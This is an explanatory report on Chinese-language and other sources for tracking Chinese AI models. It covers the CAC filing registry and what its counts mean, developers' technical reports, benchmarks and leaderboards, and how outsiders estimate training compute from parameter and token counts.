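# Chinese-language sources and benchmarks for tracking Chinese AI progress

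## What evidence about Chinese AI exists outside English papers and Western databases?

Chinese companies and laboratories develop many of the world's advanced AI models, and several kinds of public records document this work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, publishes lists of the AI services it has cleared for public use. Developers write technical reports on how they built a model and how it scored. They also make announcements to customers and, if they are publicly traded, file documents for investors. Chinese universities and companies run their own exams and rankings for language models. Readers outside China mostly learn about this material second-hand, through English papers, English-language news and a few Western databases.

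Those databases are trackers, meaning public databases or dashboards that record AI models and their properties. Three matter most here. The research group Epoch AI publishes a free, downloadable table of more than two thousand models, with smaller subsets for notable and very large ones. It defines its terms in *Data on AI Models* (2025), where it also invites readers to suggest models to add. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs the same tests on many developers' models and posts the scores beside price and speed. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report, has used Epoch's data to count notable models by country, so a Chinese model that Epoch misses will probably be missing from those counts too.

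### The main developers and their models

Competition at the frontier is largely between three companies in the United States, while dozens of firms in China produce competitive models, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary in Fortune. Eight developers appear throughout the literature. A developer's flagship is its strongest general-purpose model.

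- Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company, makes Qwen. Its flagship is Qwen4-Max, from November 2026.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a research team called Seed and a chatbot called Doubao, and its models carry one name or both. The flagship Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro came out in June 2026, as reported by 张, in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*.
- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Its current generation is V4, and the low-priced V4.1 Flash appears in the November rankings that IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) summarises.
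- Moonshot AI, a startup, makes Kimi. The latest flagship is Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its family is GLM, and GLM-5.4 arrived in November, according to 新华社's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by the state news agency Xinhua.
- Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, makes Hunyuan, which it now shortens to Hy. Hy4 is the current version.
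- MiniMax is a startup with Alibaba among its investors. Its main language models form the M series.
- Baidu, the search company, makes ERNIE (in Chinese, Wenxin). DoNews' *百度文心*, a running list of news items, has ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026 and 5.1 in May. In November Baidu added two specialised ERNIE models for business customers, and its founder said that work on the next base model would continue, as 第一财经's *百度推出两款文心应用模型* (2026) reported.

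The list of Chinese developers is still growing. Xiaomi, which sells phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025. The food-delivery company Meituan released its first LongCat model the same year and LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. Gul cites both companies as reasons outsiders find Chinese competition hard to gauge. Gul also calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai "minor players on the map". That description may fit their size but not their models, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the highest Chinese entry in the overall ranking that IT之家 reproduced for mid-November.

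Some of these flagships have open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters for download, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, and Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presented this as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. The change is smaller than that suggests, because Alibaba had opened the weights of a Max model only once before, with Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

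### Four questions about a model

Anyone who maintains a tracker needs to establish that a model exists, when it appeared, how much computation went into training it, and how capable it is.

ByteDance sells a model called Doubao-Seed-Evolving that it replaces two to four times a month, while customers keep using the same connection. At that pace there are 24 to 48 versions a year. A database could reasonably list these as one model or several dozen, which would change its count of Chinese models.

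A model's release date can also be ambiguous. Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and put it on general release on the 16th, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). That five-day gap hardly matters, but the gap for ERNIE 5.0 is about two months. DoNews dates the official version to 22 January 2026, yet its 19 November 2025 item on Baidu's results already discusses the model. Launches can also come later than planned. In June ByteDance promised its video generator Seedance 2.5 for early July, but the launch post, ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), is dated 31 July. The capability lag is the time between a US model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Analysts can change their estimate of that lag by two months by choosing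 a different release date.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. Developers seldom state it outright, so outsiders estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, plus four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Only active parameters count because many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token. According to the Korean forum post, Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but only 71 billion active ones. If Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that People's Daily gives for an earlier Qwen-based model, the total would be about 1.5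 × 10^25 operations. That token count is only an assumption, and doubling it would double the total, so an outsider can't estimate the total from the parameter count alone.

The basic tool for measuring capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Agents' Last Exam, for example, consists of more than 1,000 professional tasks from 13 groups of industries. A leaderboard is a regularly updated ranking of models by benchmark scores or users' votes. On the website Arena, people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote which. IT之家 warns that such votes reflect taste rather than absolute ability, and that scores within the margin of error amount to a tie. In one week's overall ranking, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood 29th and the older Kimi K3 stood 22nd, but their scores were 1482 ± 8 and 1488 ± 4, so the ranges overlap and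 don't show that the newer model is worse. In the separate ranking for web-interface programming, the newer model was five places ahead.

Benchmarks have their own weakness, contamination, which occurs when test questions or close copies appear in a model's training data. A model trained on an old law exam and its answer key, for example, may score well from memory. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. This year's university entrance exam is a held-out test until candidates sit it. A brand-new public test gives some protection, though less, because developers have had little time to tune their models to it. 张 makes this argument about Agents' Last Exam, which had only just come out when ByteDance reported beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on it. The argument was fair in June, but it gets weaker the longer the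 test stays online.

The table shows where to look for each of the four. "CAC registry" covers the regulator's public lists taken together.

| Source | Existence | Date | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC registry | Good for services open to the Chinese public | Date of official clearance, not of release | Nothing | Nothing; clearance is not a score |
| Technical report | Good, for developers that write one | Approximate; may come out after the model | Best source, usually through parameters and tokens | Detailed, but the developer ran or chose the tests |
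| Company announcement or stock-exchange document | Good | Best source, if the reader separates preview from release | Occasional hints, such as chips or spending | Selected scores |
| Exam or leaderboard | Only models that somebody entered | Shows only that the model existed by then | Nothing | Best source, within what the test covers |

No row has strong evidence in every column. The compute column is the weakest because it depends almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose in their technical reports.

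### Chinese-only evidence and overlooked evidence

Most of the evidence about flagship Chinese models is available in English, so language is usually not the reason Western databases miss them. DeepSeek published its report on the V3 model in English in December 2024. In 2025 Alibaba did the same for Qwen3, Moonshot for Kimi K2 and Z.ai for GLM-4.5. These reports give parameter counts and benchmark tables.

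Recent company material is also public in English. ByteDance Seed published the Seedance 2.5 announcement in English, with a button for Chinese. Two English-language technology sites covered Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on the day of its general release. Hong Kong's stock exchange requires listed companies to publish in both English and Chinese, so analysts can read the filings of Z.ai and MiniMax in English. If a tracker lacks any of this material, its maintainers overlooked it.

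Some evidence is in public code, which takes little knowledge of Chinese to read. In January 2026, an update to DeepSeek's code on GitHub contained the label "MODEL1", an early sign of a new design that observers linked to V4. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the Berlin research institute MERICS, mentions the update and credits a Chinese-language outlet, though anyone could have read the code.

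The same overview gives a rough idea of where Chinese sources do matter. Six of its seven recent developments are based on Chinese-language sources, and the seventh on an English source. Only the DeepSeek item is about a forthcoming language model. The others concern regulation, cars, cloud contracts, shopping through a chatbot and the shortage of computing resources. Seven items from one institute are a small sample, but they suggest that reading Chinese helps more with understanding the setting in which developers work than with finding the specifications of their best-known models.

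Some evidence about the models themselves exists only, or almost only, in Chinese, including the CAC's lists and the regular reports of SuperCLUE, a Chinese leaderboard. Companies on the Shenzhen exchange, such as the speech-technology firm iFlytek, are only required to file in Chinese. Benchmarks can involve both languages. For example, the well-known C-Eval has questions in Chinese, but the paper that introduced it is in English.

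Talks and posts on WeChat are harder to track. On 5 December 2026, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) covered a speech by Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of model training at ByteDance. ByteDance had posted the text in Chinese on its Seed team's WeChat account and may still publish a translation. Zhu said that ByteDance remained well behind the leading labs, and cited an industry guess that those labs train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use. Zhu also said that ByteDance had done the main training of its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

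The 200 trillion figure is hearsay about competitors, so it isn't reliable enough to use as a fact in the formula above. The remark about chips is first-hand and matters for estimates of Chinese compute based on counts of Nvidia processors. The admission of a gap is easier to believe because it goes against ByteDance's interest in looking strong, although Zhu was also explaining why the company needs to concentrate its resources.

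Chinese news reports need more care than the documents behind them, because they often omit where a number came from. 新华社 wrote that "relevant tests" showed Qwen4-Max using 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor, at about 60% lower cost per task. These figures match the results on Alibaba's in-house benchmark, Work360, for which the Korean forum post gives savings of 24–35% in tokens and 62% in cost. The state news agency was therefore very probably repeating Alibaba's figures, not confirming them independently. News sites also repeat leaderboard results secondhand. 天天值得买's *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (2026), an unsigned repost on the Sina news portal, puts ByteDance's Doubao Seed-2.0-pro first among the Chinese models in SuperCLUE's March ranking, with 71.53 points. That may well be right, but it needs checking against SuperCLUE's own report before it goes into a database.

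## What does the government registry record, and what do its counts mean?

The CAC registry is the closest thing China has to an official census of its AI services. It consists of public lists produced by three procedures: algorithm filing, filing and registration. The filing list had 1,245 entries at the end of October 2026, but that total is not the number of Chinese AI models, for several reasons that mostly follow from the law. The government set up the lists to monitor services that can influence the public, and information about technical progress is only a by-product.

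### The rules

The first rules took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or news items a user sees next. They introduced algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation, meaning those that could sway or organise large numbers of people. Article 24 gives providers ten working days after launching a service to report their name, the service's form and field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Article 27 adds a security assessment. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, took the deadline as a sign that the government originally wanted a record of services already running, since permission would have to come before launch. Bit Wise read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed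 lawyers who had guided AI companies through the procedures.

The deep synthesis rules, which took effect in January 2023, extended these duties to software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. They distinguish service providers, which offer products to users, from technical supporters, which supply the underlying technology. A company that does both may file twice. Baidu, for example, has one algorithm filing for the ERNIE app and website and another for the ERNIE products it sells to companies, so a single model takes up two rows on the algorithm list.

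The Interim Measures for generative AI services followed in the summer of 2023. Article 17 again requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion. Under Article 2, the Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exempts a bank's internal assistant, a university's experimental model and a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad.

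The CAC kept algorithm filing and added a much more demanding review for generative AI services, although nothing in Article 17 points to a new procedure. Chinese lawyers began to call this a "dual filing system" (双备案制). The CAC did little to explain the change. According to Bit Wise, the only hint was that the CAC published the results of the new review through its provincial offices and on a page of its national website separate from the algorithm list. One lawyer said that practice had started first and that formal law might follow.

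English translations add to the confusion because many writers translate both 备案 (filing) and 登记 (registration) as "registration". Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports more than 200 "registered large models", which are filings, and 147 AI applications, which are registrations in the stricter sense. Anyone who copies a figure from an English article should check which Chinese term it refers to.

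### From application to filing number

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, from Guangzhou's city government, explains the procedures to local companies. Companies file algorithms online. A company first submits information about itself and, once officials have checked it, describes the algorithm and the products that use it. It also supplies a signed undertaking, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a safety self-assessment, and a text for publication. The published text covers the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, and where and why the company uses it. Bit Wise's sources described this stage as relatively easy and largely a formality.

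The process ends there for many products, but a generative AI service for the public usually has to go on to the filing itself. The Guangzhou guide breaks the filing down roughly as follows.

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents. These include a security assessment report, the service agreement, a privacy policy, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also has to describe its training data and how the model works.
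3. It assesses the model internally and sets up test accounts for the officials.
4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If the result is unsatisfactory, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If the result is good, the application goes to the national office.
6. The national office repeats both the document review and the technical review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start the filing again.

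One kind of test account includes the moderation that the company has added around the model, and the other leaves it off. The second kind presumably lets officials see what the model would answer on its own, so a company can't rely entirely on filters to pass.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just forward the paperwork to Beijing. According to the Guangzhou guide, Guangdong's provincial office does run tests, though practice may differ elsewhere. Some lawyers also believed that the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies, but could not say which ones.

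No official document explains what the testers ask. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected content security to come first, which fits the 2023 rules' requirement that chatbots' output reflect "core socialist values". A filing number is thus reasonable evidence that a model handled politically sensitive questions to the regulator's satisfaction, but not of how well it does mathematics or writes code.

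Registration covers applications that directly call a model that has already been filed, such as a tutoring app that sends its users' questions to Qwen. It requires less than filing because the model has already been reviewed. The developer doesn't need to submit a security assessment report and receives a "launch number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number. The Guangzhou guide describes the same process for both procedures, ending at the national office, but the CAC's own notices assign registration to its local offices.

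### A licence or a registration?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy give different accounts of whether the government uses the filing procedure to decide which models the public may use or mostly to keep a record of them. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators came to treat filing more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observation that many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence before launch.

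The procedure supports Sheehan's account, at least for filing. Officials get access to a model before launch, can request changes as many times as they like, and issue the filing number only at the end. Bit Wise likewise concluded that regulators can keep a product offline if they dislike its content controls. Zhang's description fits algorithm filing and registration better. It may also be accurate about the formal law, in which none of this is called a "licence".

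A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the registration process. If its model falls short, the company adjusts it and tries again, and some companies repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only the models that pass, so if a known Chinese chatbot is missing from the list, an outsider can't tell whether its developer is still adjusting and resubmitting it, is waiting its turn or never applied.

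The burden on companies has probably eased since those interviews. In 2024 one lawyer said that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications, and that August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a short news item on a February press conference, says that Beijing's officials later began to guide applicants one to one and reported that the average filing time had fallen to two months. A faster procedure raises the number of filings in a given year even if developers build no more models.

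### What an entry contains

Each public entry gives the name of the service, the organisation that filed it, the province or city, the date and the filing number. For example, the entry for Apple Intelligence lists a local subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), as the filer. Apple first completed the filing on 8 July 2026 and received a number that begins with "Shanghai-", according to 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026). For this service, the regulator also records a "scenario", meaning the kind of device. The entry at first covered only phones, and the Shanghai office added tablets and laptops in November, according to 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026).

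The list has no columns for a model's version, size, training compute or test scores. Some of this information may well be in the application, where the company has to describe its training data and how the model works, but the regulator does not publish that part.

A live application must also display the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses, either in a prominent place or on its product page. A reader can therefore find out which companies' models an unfamiliar app uses, but has to check each product separately.

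### The count since 2023

The CAC updated its national list only twice between April and August 2024, but it now publishes a notice every two months. The latest is 国家网信办 (the CAC's short Chinese name)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures for January to April 2026 come from two entries in the policy database Digital Policy Alert, both titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The business news outlet 第一财经 reported the summer totals in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

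| End of | Filings, total | Added since previous row | Added per month | Registrations, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 238 | 20 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 | 37 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 24 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 36 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 60 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 62 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 67 | 955 |

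The CAC added 238 filings in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. If November and December together add as many filings as September and October did, the total for 2026 will be 630, about 40% more than in 2025.

Each total for 2026 equals the previous total plus the new filings. Article 17 also provides for cancelling filings, yet no filings ever seem to be subtracted from the total. The figure of 1,245 is therefore best read as the number of services that have ever completed a filing, some of which may have since shut down.

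Enforcement is one possible cause of the jump from 36 filings a month to 60 in the spring of 2026. In April the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, and its targets included companies that had skipped filing or registration. By early July local offices had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and Huawei had added a check of filing status to its app store. These figures come from the CAC, as reported in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest that the law firm Merits & Tree produced partly with AI. A company that wants its app in Huawei's store now has a strong reason to file, even if its model is old or ordinary. Faster reviews of the kind Beijing described would also raise the count.

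The filing and registration lists clearly don't contain every AI product that people in China can use. They had 1,586 entries between them at the end of June, so even if every listed service had been among the 14,000 offending products, more than 12,000 of those products would have had no entry of their own. Some didn't necessarily need one, since several apps can belong to a single listed service, and the campaign also covered other offences, such as missing labels on AI-generated content.

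Registrations have grown faster than filings. Local offices added 46 registrations in January and February and 224 in September and October, nearly five times as many. Registrations cover applications that run on models the CAC had already cleared, so the increase is a sign of wider use and does not mean there are more models.

### Who files, and where

*China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, analyses more than 6,000 records from before the end of November 2025, drawn from two datasets. The first combines filings and registrations, and Qian used it to study who develops models and who deploys them. "Developing" here includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so an adapted version of someone else's open model counts as a developed one. "Deploying" means using a Chinese model without changing it. The second dataset contains algorithm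 filings under the deep synthesis rules, and Qian used it to look more closely at what the major developers offer.

At the end of 2025 the CAC's filings and registrations totalled 1,183, so around four-fifths of the 6,000 records must be algorithm filings. These describe functions such as speech generation or virtual presenters. A large company can have many of them for a few underlying models, so the 6,000 total is not a count of models. Qian built the first dataset partly on earlier work by the consultancy Trivium China and warns that both datasets are imperfectly cleaned and may have gaps.

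Private companies have accounted for most development and most deployment in every year since 2023. State bodies have become more active but remain second. Among state-owned enterprises, Qian counts seven models from the IT group Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Universities and government offices also file models, often for narrow purposes. Tongji University's civil engineers have CivilGPT, and an information centre of the Guangxi regional government has a legal model for dealings with South-East Asia. Deployments include five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks.

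This is decent evidence against the idea that the state builds most of China's AI. It is weaker evidence about the state's influence, because an entry names the filer but has no field for investors, subsidies or customers. Military systems, where the state's share is presumably very high, are absent from the registry.

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of all development and deployment in the records, and the top three alone account for over 60%. Money and talent explain part of this, but Qian also points to subsidies. Dozens of cities in these five provinces pay a one-off reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. For comparison, MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing for the final, reinforcement-learning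 stage of training its M1 model. Rewards this large can influence where a company files and whether it files at all.

City governments cite these numbers as proof of their strength in AI. Beijing said in January 2026 that it had 30% of the national total. That was somewhat high, because 30% of the 748 filings at the end of 2025 would be 224, and Beijing had only 216 at the end of February. The city may have divided by an older national total. By 28 October it had 325, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or about 26% of the national total three days later.

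Qian also found a surge after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Deployments rose about three months later and newly developed models about six months later. Review takes two to three months for a deployment and two to five for a developed model, so companies in the first wave must have applied almost immediately. This fits the many reports of firms hurrying to add DeepSeek to their products. Companies in the second wave applied roughly one to four months after R1 came out. That is little time to plan and train a large model from scratch, so many of these entries were probably fine-tuned versions of existing models or projects already under way. The timing makes a reaction to DeepSeek plausible, but rewards for filing were also rising then and could account for some of the increase.

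The algorithm filings show that leading developers sell many different products, in shopping, office software, entertainment and much else, but they don't show where the companies' effort goes. A shopping assistant and a flagship language model each take up one row, whatever they cost to build, so Alibaba could spend nearly all its computing power on the next Qwen and its filings would look the same. The variety of the filings is therefore not enough to support the broader conclusion Qian draws from it, that most leading developers are pursuing specialised commercial products and few are concentrating on ever more capable general models.

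### Why the count doesn't measure capability

The clearest problem is that one entry normally covers a whole model family. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are very different models, and R1 set off the surge just described, yet both fall under a single "DeepSeek" entry that dates from the company's first filing. During 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released a long series of much better models, but these remained three entries in the registry: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The leading developers' models improved that year, yet Qian found that their new filings slowed. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Evolving is an extreme case, because the model is constantly replaced and this kind of list can't capture the changes.

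Under the algorithm filing rules, updates were supposed to be recorded, but according to Qian only a few developers refiled their models, in 2022 and 2023. Changes to existing filings are also rare. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 mentions 133 new services and one changed entry.

The count can also overstate the number of independently built models, because many entries can share one underlying model. If ten tutoring companies fine-tune the same open version of Qwen and offer the results to the public, the filing list may grow by ten without any new independently built model. In July 2026, for example, the CAC cleared the first seven AI services that run on the phone itself. One was the Doubao model for Nubia phones, although Doubao had already been available to the public for years. Apple's service also overlaps with existing models. Alibaba has said that Qwen will be integrated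 into it, and Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support.

The registry's dates also run late. Qian estimates that publication usually comes two to five months after submission and treats the dates as about three months late on average, which is longer than the gap between some consecutive versions of the same model. Subtracting three months from every date wouldn't fully correct this, because the delay varies between cases. If Beijing's reported average of two months is right, the delay has also shrunk, and the subtraction would make recent entries too early on average.

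The registry does not cover every model. Article 2 exempts internal tools, research systems and services for users abroad, and military work is also outside the system. Some omissions may be temporary, as Bit Wise suggested that companies might launch overseas first while they waited for clearance at home. It also suggested that they might turn to business customers, for whom the hurdles are lower, but industry insiders reported that officials sometimes asked for a filing even when a product was meant only for enterprises.

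The best available estimate of the share of models missing from the registry dates from May 2024. The technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models that month, of which only about 45% had completed the filing, according to Bit Wise. That left roughly 168 unfiled. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56% of the remaining models had, and more than 100 had not. Some of their developers were presumably waiting for approval, as the procedure was less than a year old. The 45% is too old to apply to today's models, because the CAC's total has grown more than sixfold since August 2024, when it stood at 190.

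### What the registry shows well

The registry is most useful for finding out which AI services may legally operate for the Chinese public and who is responsible for them. Each entry links a product name to a legal entity and a place, which helps because a chatbot, its model and the company behind it can have three unrelated names. An entry also shows that a working system existed by a certain date, because officials had to test it before registering it.

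The registry also includes foreign companies, and Qian mentions Tesla among a few foreign filers. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Apple and Samsung were among the seven companies with cleared phone services on the list of 15 July 2026, alongside Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. A count of filings is therefore not strictly a count of Chinese developers. The entries were still valuable news for anyone following these companies. According to 凤凰网科技, Apple completed its filing in July, opened some features to testers on 4 November and planned the general release for December. Apple's entry thus appeared about five months before the planned release, whereas models already available abroad or as open weights usually enter the registry after they are released.

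New categories in the registry show what the regulator has started to worry about. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026, with provisions against emotional dependence and special protection for children and old people. The CAC's notice for September and October listed one filing for such a service and three for phones.

The lists are also useful for finding developers that English-language coverage misses, such as Tongji's civil engineers. Someone maintaining a tracker can take candidates from the lists and look for the version, size and release date elsewhere. Most filed services are neither large nor technically new, so how many belong in a database like Epoch AI's depends on its criteria.

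Provincial offices announce new filings on their WeChat accounts as they go along, so they are a faster source than the national notices. Shanghai, for example, announced a batch of 16 on 27 July 2026, seven weeks before the CAC published its national totals for July and August.

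## What do Chinese developers' technical reports disclose?

Technical reports fill many of the gaps in the registry. Developers publish them voluntarily and choose what to include. Some reports come close to explaining how to build the model, while others read more like marketing.

### What a report contains

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows the usual order. It describes the architecture first, then the software that ran the training. It then covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and post-training, the later stages that make the model better at reasoning, following instructions and using tools. It ends with the full benchmark results.

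Most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Reports therefore give both the total number of parameters and the number active, or used for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and 49 billion.

Outsiders can check the parameter totals. V4-Flash has 43 layers with 257 experts each, and every expert consists of three grids of 4,096 × 2,048 numbers. That comes to 278 billion parameters, and the rest of the network can easily account for the other 6 billion. Since the weights are open, anyone can also download the files and count. The weights don't show how many tokens the models were trained on, so outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's figures of 32 trillion for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro.

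Several other reports disclose about as much about size and data. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026), MiniMax's *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) all give parameter counts and a token count. Alibaba did the same for Qwen3 in 2025.

Model cards, the shorter descriptions that developers publish with a model, tend to disclose less than technical reports. Tencent's *Hy3* gives both parameter counts, but its table of contents lists no section on pre-training. The summary in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the architecture in detail, including the number of attention heads, but omits the number of training tokens.

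ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) opens with customer uses, prices and the tests ByteDance ran, whereas a DeepSeek report would explain the architecture at that point. ByteDance offered the models through its own apps and cloud service, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), so outsiders can't count the parameters from model files either.

In the table, a dash means that the developer's summary of the model gives no figure. The last column estimates training compute by applying the rule of thumb to these figures.

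| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Hardware hours | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | – | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | – | 3.0 × 10^24 |
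| Z.ai GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | – | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax-M2 (2025) | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | – | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | – | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | – | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion | 45 trillion | – | 4.3 × 10^24 |
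| Tencent Hy3 (2026) | 295 billion | 21 billion | – | – | – |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – | – |
| ByteDance Seed2.0 (2026) | – | – | – | – | – |

V4.1-Flash's active parameter count is ambiguous because the model uses 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing an answer. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position, so each token presumably goes through the whole network, and 16 billion is the better figure for estimating training compute. Using 8 billion would halve the estimate. DeepSeek also puts the model's active parameters at a quarter of V4-Pro's, which would be about 12 billion, halfway between the two figures. The total parameter count is ambiguous too, because the 552 billion figure excludes another 196 billion parameters in a kind of lookup memory.

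Z.ai gives two figures for the number of tokens used to train GLM-5, 27 trillion and 28.5 trillion. The larger figure includes a middle stage of training on longer documents, so it is the right one for estimating total compute.

The date on a technical report can also mislead readers about when a model was released. Tencent released the weights of Hunyuan-A13B, a model with 80 billion parameters and 13 billion active, in June 2025. A copy of the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) on a preprint server is dated September 2026, so a tracker that took the release date from the paper would put it more than a year too late.

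Passages about chips are perhaps the easiest to misread. Z.ai says that it adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, but the work it describes mostly involves running the finished model efficiently. DeepSeek used both Nvidia and Huawei hardware to test one of V4's techniques for moving data between chips, and the speed-ups it reports are for generating text. Neither statement shows which chips were used for pre-training.

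### Reconstructing training compute

The rule of thumb is usually written C ≈ 6ND, with N for active parameters and D for training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24, about 3% more. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high.

DeepSeek-V3 is useful for teaching the method because DeepSeek also published its GPU-hours, which allow a second calculation. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million of them, of which pre-training took 2.664 million. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that the company made for China under the US export rules of the time. An H800 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the pre-training hours would have yielded:

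2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The 3.3 × 10^24 from the formula is 35% of that maximum, a share called the hardware utilisation. Utilisation is commonly 30–50% in large training runs and always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a less precise 8-bit format, which the chip processes twice as fast. Measured against the higher maximum for 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation was 17%.

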